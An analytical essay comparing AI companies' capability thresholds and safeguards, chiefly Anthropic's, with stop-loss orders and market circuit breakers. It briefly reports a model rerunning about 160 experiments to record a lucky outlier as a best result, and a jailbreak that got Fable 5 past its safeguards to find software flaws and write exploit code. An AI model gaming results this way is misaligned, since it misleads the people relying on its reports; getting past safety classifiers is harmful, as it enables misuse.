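METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%, though the two results should cause very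 different levels of concern.

Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic did not have similar conversations with people whose answers implied low risk, so any errors it corrected were probably in one direction. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. It also objected that Anthropic had stated in the survey's title and opening that the results would help rule the threshold in or out. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR doubted that people judge AI's effect on their own work well.

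METR's most important objection is that Anthropic asked whether the model could replace researchers, when AI could speed up research dramatically without doing so. For example, models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. Even in a perfect survey, a "no" from every participant would not rule out such a speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer most needs to know whether a model's capabilities have jumped when it has just finished training, and at that point there are no months of public use to draw on.

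Anthropic's known response is limited. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and dropped its objection to that answer from an updated version of the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

METR had sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, thirteen days before the Mythos Preview system card came out. In the card, Anthropic reported a new survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its software. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time, but wrote that it suspected they would have lowered the numbers. That may be true, but a survey can do little to change a company's view if the company expects to persuade the most worried respondents to revise their answers.

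In April, Anthropic relied more on its experience of using the model in daily work than on the survey or the slope ratio. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination under the policy, talked with staff and observed their work, and judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company admitted that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult to make" legible to outsiders.

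Anthropic published some examples of failure. In one, after speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best result. In another, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. A good junior researcher would not work like this for long, so the examples are evidence against full replacement of researchers. They are weaker evidence against METR's scenario, in which people supervise the model and catch such errors. Anthropic considered that scenario unlikely. It argued that AI research already receives so much talent and computing power that a narrow skill would have to be extreme to double its pace, and that staff would notice such a skill.

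Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February, had already allowed for this kind of judgement. In it, Anthropic said it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and asked instead for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety. This is probably an honest account of the state of testing. As a result, though, outsiders can no longer check whether a model has passed a threshold by comparing a score with a number, and have to decide whether an argument is convincing.

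### Conflicting readings of the research threshold

By August, the judgement had become harder. Anthropic's staff were using Claude to write a "large majority" of the code merged into its products' codebases, and Benzinga (2026) reported that the company believed AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to a passage of the August Risk Report quoted by Axios. A security blogger's post on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also noted that the rating for automated research was "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

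METR reviewed this report too, with much more access to private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The same week, Anthropic told investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted findings.

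These people disagree partly because the estimate is so wide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

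By a rough calculation, if Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year had continued and Mythos Preview had added a single extra 5.8 points, the year's progress would have been about 1.4 times the usual amount. METR's range includes both that figure and a lasting doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic's September view that the jump was a one-time event could therefore be correct, and so could Cotra's. I would put more weight on METR's central estimate than on either end of the range, which makes the threshold a close call at best.

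Outsiders can do little to narrow the range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. For Anthropic's threshold, the public has no equivalent of the live share prices that allowed anyone who had them to calculate the correct S&P 500 when the published figure was out of date in August 2015.

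#### What to assume when a test cannot decide

A rule can still work when it is unclear whether a model has passed the threshold, if it specifies what to assume in that case. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the threshold, and applied its safeguards anyway. The exact answer mattered less because the safeguards already existed. OpenAI similarly tightened security in August because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability.

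For automated research, Anthropic instead treated Mythos Preview as below the threshold, despite its doubts. Assuming that the model had crossed it would have been much more burdensome here. A company cannot use a classifier to block its own researchers from using a model for research without giving up most of the benefit, and Anthropic's remaining promises of delay apply to this threshold. The company therefore made the cautious assumption where doing so was a small burden. That is understandable, but it means that when a test cannot be read, the company has the most freedom where its commitment would be hardest to keep.

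### A leap in an area without a threshold

A stop-loss on a whole portfolio works whatever causes the loss, because a war, a fraud and a banking crisis all reduce the portfolio's value. AI capability thresholds have no such common measure, so a developer has to list the dangers beforehand, and a model can become much more dangerous in a way that is not on the list.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers hacking, where Mythos Preview made its largest jump. Besides the Firefox results, Anthropic reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write code to exploit them. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated corporate network attack, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No frontier model had done this before. But the simulated network lacked active defences, and the model failed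 a separate exercise on industrial control systems. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

These abilities were the main reason Anthropic kept the model from general release, a step its policy did not require. It monitored partners for misuse but did not block their requests, so that defenders could work freely. On 9 June, nine weeks later, it released the successor model to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers that pass hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered the version without those safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a few trusted partners. It assessed hacking outside the system card's section on its policy's thresholds.

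OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have cybersecurity thresholds. In 2026, OpenAI could not rule out the High level for its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. It later placed Astra at Critical. Outsiders could see from these labels which rules applied and hold the company to them. The labels did not lead to a longer wait than Anthropic's. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. The two waits are only loosely comparable, since Anthropic was preparing a different model for the public and OpenAI was preparing the same one.

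One can read Anthropic's decision as a success for discretion. The company recognised the danger, gave defenders a head start and had safeguards in place before it offered a similar model to everyone. A cybersecurity threshold would have required much the same, but it might have relied on the wrong test. A commitment tied to Cybench scores, for instance, could not have distinguished Mythos Preview from any later model that also solved every challenge.

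The less flattering reading is that the policy was irrelevant to Anthropic's most important release decision of the spring. The policy made no promise about hacking, so the company would not have broken one by releasing Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April. Its employees and critics could have argued that the release was reckless, but they could not have pointed to a rule against it.

I find the second reading more useful for judging pre-agreed rules, though the decision itself looks good. Mythos Preview was probably ahead of its competitors at hacking, so Anthropic could hold it back without immediately losing customers to an equally capable public model. People adopt rules in advance for harder decisions, when a rival has caught up and waiting has become expensive. One good decision under easier conditions is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do then.

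Anthropic has revised its policy since April but has still not added a threshold for hacking, and its August Risk Report has no threat model for it. Anthropic explains in the July policy that the document is not meant to be comprehensive and is kept to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Hacking was the risk that led Anthropic to withhold a model from the public, so it is hard to see why it should be left off the list, even though a short list is easier to test and prepare for and most hacking does far less damage than a pandemic.

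## Whipsaws: triggers that fire and then prove mistaken

A whipsaw occurs when a trigger fires shortly before the movement that set it off reverses, so that acting does more harm than good. Suppose a stop-loss order sells a $100 share when its price falls to $90, and a month later the price is back at $100. An investor who then buys the share back is $10 poorer than if they had done nothing.

In a whipsaw, the rule triggers on time but the warning is misleading, whereas in a gap the warning is correct but comes too late for anyone to act at the planned level. Some events involve both, as on 24 August 2015, when some investors' stop orders sold fund shares far below the stop price and the market started to recover within minutes.

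Protecting against gaps tends to cause more whipsaws. An investor worried about gaps can raise the stop to $95, and a developer can widen its buffer, but an earlier trigger also fires on more movements that come to nothing. The developer therefore has to decide how many false alarms it will accept.

### When a stop-loss raises returns

In *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, Kaminski and Lo (2014) worked out when a stop-loss improves an investor's average return. Under their rule, the investor sells everything if the portfolio's returns over the last *J* periods add up to a loss greater than γ. The investor then holds a safe asset and buys back in after the first period in which the portfolio returns at least δ. For example, an investor might sell after losing more than 10% over three months, and buy back in after a month in which the portfolio gains at least 2%.

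They define the stopping premium as the average return with the rule minus the average return without it. The two returns differ only while the investor is out of the market, so

stopping premium = *p* × (*r*f − E[*r* | out]),

where *p* is the share of time spent out, *r*f is the return on the safe asset, and E[*r* | out] is what the portfolio earns on average during those periods. The stop pays if the portfolio does worse than the safe asset while the investor is away.

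Whether it does depends on how returns behave after a loss. If prices follow a random walk, past returns don't help predict future ones, so the portfolio's average return is the same whether the investor is in or out. The premium is then −*p*π, where π is the portfolio's usual advantage over the safe asset, and no choice of settings can make it positive. For example, an investor who gives up a 6-point advantage a fifth of the time loses 1.2 points a year.

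With momentum, losses tend to continue and a stop can help. Kaminski and Lo use the model

*r*ₜ = μ + ρ(*r*ₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ,

where μ is the average return, εₜ is random noise, and ρ is the fraction of one period's surprise that carries over to the next. A stop usually fires after an unusually bad period, typically at least one standard deviation (σ) below average, so the next return should be lower than usual by about ρσ. With reasonable settings, the stop therefore pays if ρσ is at least π, or

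ρ ≥ π/σ.

The right-hand side is the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return per unit of risk. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is equivalent to a monthly ratio of about 0.29, so a monthly stop would be sure to pay if 29% of each month's surprise carried over into the next, which is a lot of momentum for a financial market.

If ρ is negative, returns are mean-reverting, so gains tend to follow losses. The investor then sells just before the rebound, and the premium is negative.

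### The test on American futures

Kaminski and Lo tried the rule on daily prices from January 1993 to November 2011, switching between S&P 500 futures and futures on ten-year US government bonds. They measured losses over windows from three days to more than two years and tested several exit and re-entry levels for each window.

Short windows mostly lost money, but some windows of several months or longer raised the average return and reduced volatility. In one monthly version, the return rose by 1.5 percentage points a year and volatility fell by 5 points. The exit level affected the results more than the re-entry level did.

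These results suggest that losses in shares persisted over months but not over days. However, the best combinations may have done well partly by chance, because Kaminski and Lo tested many of them on a single nineteen-year period with few separate declines long enough to test a slow stop.

They also left out trading costs, which make whipsaws worse because every mistaken exit requires two trades. *Dynamic trading and behavioral finance* (Remorov, 2016), a thesis that Lo supervised, added these costs and studied individual American shares. Tight stops tended to do worse than holding the shares, because they led to too many trades. Stops could still do better than holding when a share's returns had enough momentum.

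ACFR's *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk*, from a finance research centre in Auckland, summarises a longer study of trailing stops, which move up as the price rises. The study covers American shares from 1926 to 2016. The stops lowered average returns but also reduced the risk of large losses. After trading costs, stops tighter than 10% no longer reduced that risk, partly because trading costs rise when markets fall. Looser stops still did.

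### How accurate a trigger has to be

Many investors use stops because they fear a change in market conditions, such as the start of a crisis. Kaminski and Lo model such a change as a switch between two regimes. The portfolio's average return is μ₁ in the good regime, which is higher than the safe asset's return, and μ₂ in the bad regime, which is lower.

While out of the market, the investor gives up μ₁ − *r*f in good periods and saves *r*f − μ₂ in bad ones. Let *a* be the share of the time out that falls in the bad regime. The stop breaks even or better if

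*a*(*r*f − μ₂) ≥ (1 − *a*)(μ₁ − *r*f),

which rearranges to

*a* ≥ (μ₁ − *r*f) / (μ₁ − μ₂).

If shares beat the safe asset even in the bad regime, the right-hand side is more than 1 and no stop is accurate enough. The worse the bad regime, the less accurate the stop has to be. Kaminski and Lo suggest this may help explain why stops are popular, since an investor who is very pessimistic about crises can reasonably use a stop that is often wrong.

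For S&P 500 futures, they estimate average returns of 22.3% a year in the good regime and −39.0% in the bad one. Bond futures returned about 1.2%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

(22.3 − 1.2) / (22.3 + 39.0) ≈ 34%.

Their estimates appear to put the market in the bad regime about 28% of the time, so a stop that fired at random would be right about that often. A useful stop therefore has to be only a little better than chance, but many of the short ones they tested evidently were not.

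### False alarms when the possible loss is very large

The same calculation applies to a developer deciding whether to pause when a trigger fires. Suppose that continuing gains *B* if the model is safe and loses *L* if it is dangerous, while pausing yields 0. (Here *L* is a loss, not the safeguard lead time.) If *q* is the chance that the model is dangerous given that the trigger has fired, continuing is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* on average. Pausing is at least as good when

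*q* ≥ *B* / (*B* + *L*).

This is the accuracy condition again, with *B* in place of μ₁ − *r*f and *L* in place of *r*f − μ₂. If *L* is 99 times *B*, the developer should pause whenever the chance of danger is at least 1%. It could pause a hundred times, be wrong 99 times, and break even. If 19 in 20 pauses are false alarms, the average net gain per pause is still 4*B*.

A run of false alarms is weak evidence that a threshold is too low. If 1% of a trigger's alarms are correct, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that its first 20 will all be false. After 20 false alarms, a developer would have little basis to distinguish a trigger that is barely worth having from one that is useless.

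By the same formula, a trigger is unnecessary if the chance of danger is above 1% even when the trigger has not fired, because the developer should pause either way. In the earlier rule-out example, the developer started with a 10% chance that its model was above the threshold. If *L* were 99*B*, it should have held the model back before seeing any test result, and continued only if the model failed a test good enough to bring the chance below 1%. So a developer that takes very large losses seriously needs tests that can justify continuing at least as much as it needs alarms.

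### What the 1% leaves out

The calculation treats each pause as a separate decision, but false alarms affect how people respond to later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that every false alarm makes a company 1% less likely to obey the next alarm. After 99 false alarms, the chance that it obeys the hundredth is 37%. If the hundredth alarm is real, the expected saving is about 37*B*, while the expected cost of the earlier pauses is about 63*B*. A trigger that would have broken even if the company always obeyed it therefore loses money.

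Competitors matter even more. A pause yields 0 only if it prevents the loss, but another company may release an equally dangerous model. If pausing prevents only a fraction *f* of the loss, the condition becomes

*q* ≥ *B* / (*B* + *fL*).

With *L* still at 99*B*, a pause that prevents a tenth of the loss is justified only if the chance of danger is at least 9%, and one that prevents a hundredth only if it is at least about 50%. This is the logic behind Anthropic's refusal to promise unconditional pauses. Anthropic also argues that careful developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so the argument is about what it might have to do in future.

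Amodei opposes a general pause for similar reasons, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits. He still wants developers to slow down. These positions are compatible because a delay of a few weeks gives up a much smaller *B* than an indefinite stop and gives competitors less time to catch up.

People also disagree about *L*. Someone who thinks the loss is 9 times the gain should pause only when the chance of danger reaches 10%, while someone who thinks it is 999 times the gain should pause at 0.1%. They could agree on what the tests show and still disagree about nearly every pause. A company's own *L* is also lower than society's, because the company keeps much of the gain from continuing while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a company that honestly applied the formula to its own profits would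 pause too rarely.

### A threshold that Anthropic judged too low

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not require the safeguards themselves.

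Anthropic said it chose the original threshold so that it would have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that the abilities it first had in mind would not justify the stronger safeguards. In terms of the formula, it lowered its estimate of how much danger the trigger indicated. Anthropic does not mention any model that had already set off the trigger, so this was a false alarm that the company predicted and prevented.

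The change is a reasonable response to that new estimate. Extra testing costs much less than a full set of safeguards, so it can be worthwhile even when danger is much less likely. But the company that decided the safeguards were unnecessary would also have paid for them, and there had been no false alarm for outsiders to examine. The same revision added a threshold for AI that can significantly speed up AI development, so it did not only weaken the policy.

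#### Levels and rates

For most thresholds, an on-trend model that follows an above-trend one does not create a whipsaw, though it can look like one. When Claude Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview remained just as able to break into computers. Unlike a price, which can return to its old level and undo a loss, a model's weights keep their abilities, so a developer that added safeguards for Mythos Preview would still have needed them.

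A threshold for the pace of progress is more vulnerable to whipsaws, because the pace can fall again. If Anthropic had paused in April because its slope ratio was above 2, it would have learned by September that the jump was probably a one-time event. Like a stop-loss order, which works best when losses persist, a pause triggered by faster progress works best when the faster pace lasts.

Even a noisy measure of the pace of AI progress could justify a pause if the stakes are high. The method that Ho and colleagues tested raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. Suppose the method never missed a real change, and that the pace changed in one period out of ten. Its alarms would then be right about 23% of the time, and pausing would be worthwhile if the loss prevented by a correct pause were at least 3.4 times the gain given up in a mistaken one. A catastrophe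 would easily exceed that ratio, but competitors and lost credibility could raise the required ratio considerably.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The clearest reversal of 2026 involved export controls that the US government imposed on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a disputed jailbreak prompted the order.

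According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

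If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get elsewhere, so *f* in the formula was close to zero and turning off the model prevented very little harm. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would begin returning the next day.

The evidence that the alarm was false comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a strong financial interest in saying so. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The stop also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic could presumably have trained it with the model still available, and the classifier also flags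 more harmless coding requests.

A comparison with weaker models might have avoided most of the disruption. On the day of the order, Anthropic reported that other public models could find the same flaws. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the June jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion. When Anthropic published this proposal, governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

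### The cost to legitimate users

A safeguard that blocks individual requests can produce false alarms every day. Fable 5's classifiers pass flagged requests to a weaker model, so a false alarm usually results in a worse answer rather than none. Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin makes small jailbreaks less dangerous, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material.

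The fallback to the older model happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to early company data reported by the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. The rate varied widely between users. Someone planning a holiday would rarely notice the fallback, but programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" or "hook" could be enough to set off the classifier. it-daily's *False Positives* describes a developer who was switched to the older model after asking for a search for unused lines of code.

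Biology provides a better measure of how many requests were stopped unnecessarily. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's very broad biology classifier in August, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic was therefore willing to let through roughly 85 of every hundred requests that the original classifier had stopped two months earlier.

That is a high rate of false alarms, but the formula easily allows it. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone trying to build a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere, and sending a student's question to a weaker model does little harm. The harm to professional researchers is much greater. After the August update, the classifier still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Delaying new medicines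 does real harm, though nobody appears to have estimated how much it did in this case.

Developers can also hide false alarms from the people they affect. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against some uses in AI development. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible to users and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Users cannot report false alarms they do not know about, so a developer that hides a safeguard loses the evidence it needs to improve it.

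Outside testers have a related problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, points out that a score with the classifiers on can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them, while a score with them off describes a model the public cannot use. A strong response to one threshold can therefore make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the model has crossed the next.

### When to lift a safeguard

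A rule for imposing safeguards when a trigger fires needs a matching rule for lifting them. In Kaminski and Lo's formula, a stop-loss rule's accuracy depends on the whole time the investor is out of the market, so a stop-loss that fires correctly can still lose money if the investor stays out through the recovery. Likewise, a safeguard kept after the reason for it has gone adds to the burden of the alarm every day. A developer that expects safeguards to be permanent also has more reason to argue that the trigger never fired. If it hasn't set the exit condition in advance, it will have to choose one while the pause is costing it money.

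The score that turns safeguards on should be higher than the score below which they turn off. A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would switch constantly, so engineers leave a gap between the two levels. Random error in test scores can cause the same problem. Suppose a system's true score is 100, each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and safeguards come on at 100 and go off below 100. They would then switch at about half of all tests. If they went off only below 95, safeguards that were already on would go off at about 0.6% of tests.

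The gap between the levels can cause losses, as the trailing stops in the ACFR summary illustrate. With a 10% setting, an investor sells a $100 share at $90 and buys it back once it has risen 10% from its lowest point. If the share falls to $70, the investor buys back at $77 and saves $13. If it falls no lower than $90, the investor buys back at $99 and loses $9. A narrower gap would reduce the loss from each mistake but cause more mistakes.

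A finished model does not usually become less capable, so a developer can seldom wait for its score to fall before lifting safeguards. But a better test might rule out the dangerous ability, or defenders might fix the software flaws that the model could exploit. The thresholds for applying and lifting safeguards should therefore differ in the strength of evidence they require. For instance, a developer might apply safeguards when it cannot show that the chance of danger is below 1%, and lift them only when it can show that the chance is below 0.2%. This would suit precautionary safeguards especially well, since a developer applies them before it knows whether they are necessary.

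Current policies have some rules for ending delays but very little on lifting safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong over time and gives no condition for removing them. Its August narrowing of the biology classifier was compatible with that promise, since the company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. But it had not published a standard beforehand that the new version had to meet.

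Anthropic's two promises to delay include exit conditions. A delay that begins because Anthropic has a clear lead ends once it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or once it no longer believes its lead is significant. If the lead disappears first, the delay could end while the model is as dangerous as before. A delay that begins because all its competitors are careful ends once Anthropic's own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires stronger evidence to lift safeguards than to apply them.

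Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's latest voluntary delay postpones the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to gain time for security improvements. Outsiders can easily check a date, which is also why exchanges halt trading for a fixed time. But a trading halt only has to give buyers time to return, while Anthropic has to finish the security work, which may take longer than six weeks.

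## Magnet effects: when an approaching threshold speeds up the crossing

A magnet effect is the tendency of a known threshold to draw a quantity towards it, because people who expect a rule to take effect act before it does. For example, traders who fear that an exchange is about to halt trading may hurry to sell, and their selling may push prices down to the level that causes the halt. By contrast, gaps, slow reactions and whipsaws can all happen even if nobody thinks about a threshold until something crosses it.

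A similar rush among AI developers would shorten the warning time they rely on. In the earlier example, the safeguards came too late once progress ran about 1.45 times as fast as usual, so even a moderate rush near the threshold could cause a developer's plan to fail.

### Why a coming halt makes investors sell

The classic argument is in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994). Some traders, such as a fund that has to raise cash, need to trade even though they have no special information. They would normally spread their selling over time because large orders move prices. If a halt might stop them from selling later, they sell more now.

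Suppose that funds need to sell $2 billion of shares today, and that each $1 billion sold at once lowers the index by 0.5%. If they sell half now and half in the afternoon, the index falls by 0.5% and new buyers have time to turn up before the second half. If they sell everything now, it falls by 1%. When the index is 0.8% above the trigger, only the hurried plan causes a halt. (The numbers are invented.)

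*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed that a magnet effect can also arise among investors who, unlike those traders, don't have to trade. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through the mechanism with numbers.

Their model covers one trading day and one share, which pays out at the end of the day. News about the payout arrives all day and typically moves its expected value by about 3%. Optimists, who are right on average, own 90% of the wealth. Pessimists own the rest and expect the payout to grow by 2 percentage points less over the day. If the price falls 5% from its opening level, the market closes until the payout.

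While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. The price lies between the two groups' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. If a share is worth $100 to the optimists and $98 to the pessimists, it trades at about $99.80.

Now suppose bad news brings the price down to the threshold. Once the market closes, nobody can sell, so an optimist who still owes money could be bankrupt by the end of the day. Investors in the model will not accept any risk of losing everything, so the optimists sell shares to pay off all their debts before the close. Only the pessimists can buy those shares, so the price drops to what the pessimists will pay, even though they own just a tenth of the wealth. In the example, this lowers the price by about 1.8%, on top of the effect of the bad news. The drop would be smaller later in the day, because the two groups would be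 disagreeing about a shorter period.

Investors anticipate this, so as the price nears the threshold, each piece of bad news both lowers the expected payout and makes the forced sale more likely, and the price falls by more than the news justifies. The price becomes more volatile, which makes borrowing riskier, and the optimists start cutting their debts before the halt. In the model, volatility peaks at about 3.2% a day without a circuit breaker. With one, it reaches 6% if the price hits the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5% if it does so three-quarters of the way through.

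Higher volatility makes a halt more likely. A rough calculation that treats volatility as constant gives a price 1% above the threshold about a 23% chance of reaching it within half an hour if volatility is 3% a day, and a 42% chance if it is 4.5%. Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as this kind of difference, between the chance of reaching the threshold with a circuit breaker and the chance without one. The difference is negligible far from the threshold, grows as the price gets closer, and shrinks to zero just before the threshold, where the price would almost certainly cross even without a circuit breaker.

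Oddly, the effect on volatility is stronger when there are fewer pessimists, because the price then starts closer to the optimists' value and has further to fall. This is also the most fragile part of the model, since the optimists give up all their debt only because the payout could, in principle, fall to almost nothing before the end of the day. When the draft tests a version in which the payout can fall by no more than about half, the results hold if optimists own 30% or 60% of the wealth but reverse at 90%, the share used in the main example. The model is therefore good evidence that a magnet effect is possible, but a poor guide to how large it would be.

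### What happened in China and the United States

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020.

| Date | First halt | What followed |
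|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016, China | 5%, at 1:12 p.m. | Fell to 7% at 1:33 p.m., and the market closed |
| 7 January 2016, China | 5%, at 9:42 a.m. | Fell to 7% at 9:58 a.m., and the market closed |
| 9 March 2020, US | 7%, at 9:34:13 a.m. | Fell as far as 8.0% |
| 12 March 2020, US | 7%, at 9:35:44 a.m. | Fell as far as 9.6% |
| 16 March 2020, US | 7%, at 9:30:01 a.m. | Fell as far as 12.2% |
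| 18 March 2020, US | 7%, at 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell as far as 9.8% |

The Chinese falls look very much like a magnet effect. When trading resumed on 4 January, the index was only 2 percentage points from a closure that would prevent anyone from trading until the next day. It fell that far in less than seven minutes, and on 7 January the same fall took about a minute.

Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997. A fall of about 4.5% halted trading for half an hour, and a further fall closed the market within 24 minutes of reopening. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and industry advisers, describes a widespread view that the two triggers had been too low and too close together, which may have added to the selling.

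#### Measuring the pull in China

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, is the most detailed test of the Chinese case. It compares minute-by-minute index futures prices on the four days with the breaker to those on the ten trading days before it. As the index approached the trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely, but prices were no more likely to fall in any given minute and ordinary volatility did not rise. The main futures contract had 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes before the breaker (0.48%) and 10 in 624 minutes with it (1.60%). The jumps were also more than twice as large on average with the breaker.

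Jian and colleagues' best evidence is a comparison with an earlier period, when the index fell far enough to have triggered a halt but no circuit breaker existed. Being close to the 5% level did not make jumps more likely then. The result still rests on ten jumps in four turbulent days. They also left out everything after each first halt, because the second trigger can only fire once the first has. This is sensible, but it removes the two rapid falls from 5% to 7%, where theory predicts the strongest magnet effect.

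*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) reports a more striking result for a few Chinese shares that were rising towards their daily upper price limits while the market as a whole collapsed. The magnet effect of those limits was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. Presumably, buyers feared that a market-wide halt would stop them from buying before the shares reached their limits. But the sixfold figure holds for only one of the study's measures of closeness and for a small group of shares, so it is weak evidence about the typical size of magnet effects.

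Other researchers have studied the same episode and disagree. Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to news and added to volatility. A 2016 study by Hao, which also used intraday prices, found no magnet effect.

#### March 2020

On three of the four American dates, the index hit 7% within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March it took one second. Bad news had arrived overnight, and S&P 500 futures had already fallen as far as their own rules allowed. These crossings were closer to price gaps than to magnet effects, since share traders had almost no time to see a halt coming and sell ahead of it. On the fourth date, 18 March, the index slid towards the trigger over a couple of hours.

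The Working Group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell 6.07%, stopping short of the 7% trigger. After the halt on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% trigger but didn't reach it. On the other three days with halts, the index kept falling after trading resumed, so the group reasoned that prices were heading for a level unrelated to the 7% trigger.

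This argument shows that prices did not tend to settle at 7%, but a magnet effect requires only that the index reached 7% sooner, or more often, than it would have without the rule. Two near misses are also compatible with a modest increase in the chance of a halt. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which has never fired. It most resembles the trigger in the model because it closes the market for the day, whereas an investor with debts can often survive a 15-minute halt.

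Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an industry group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the same market falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, but cautioned that it was hard to tell what would have happened otherwise.

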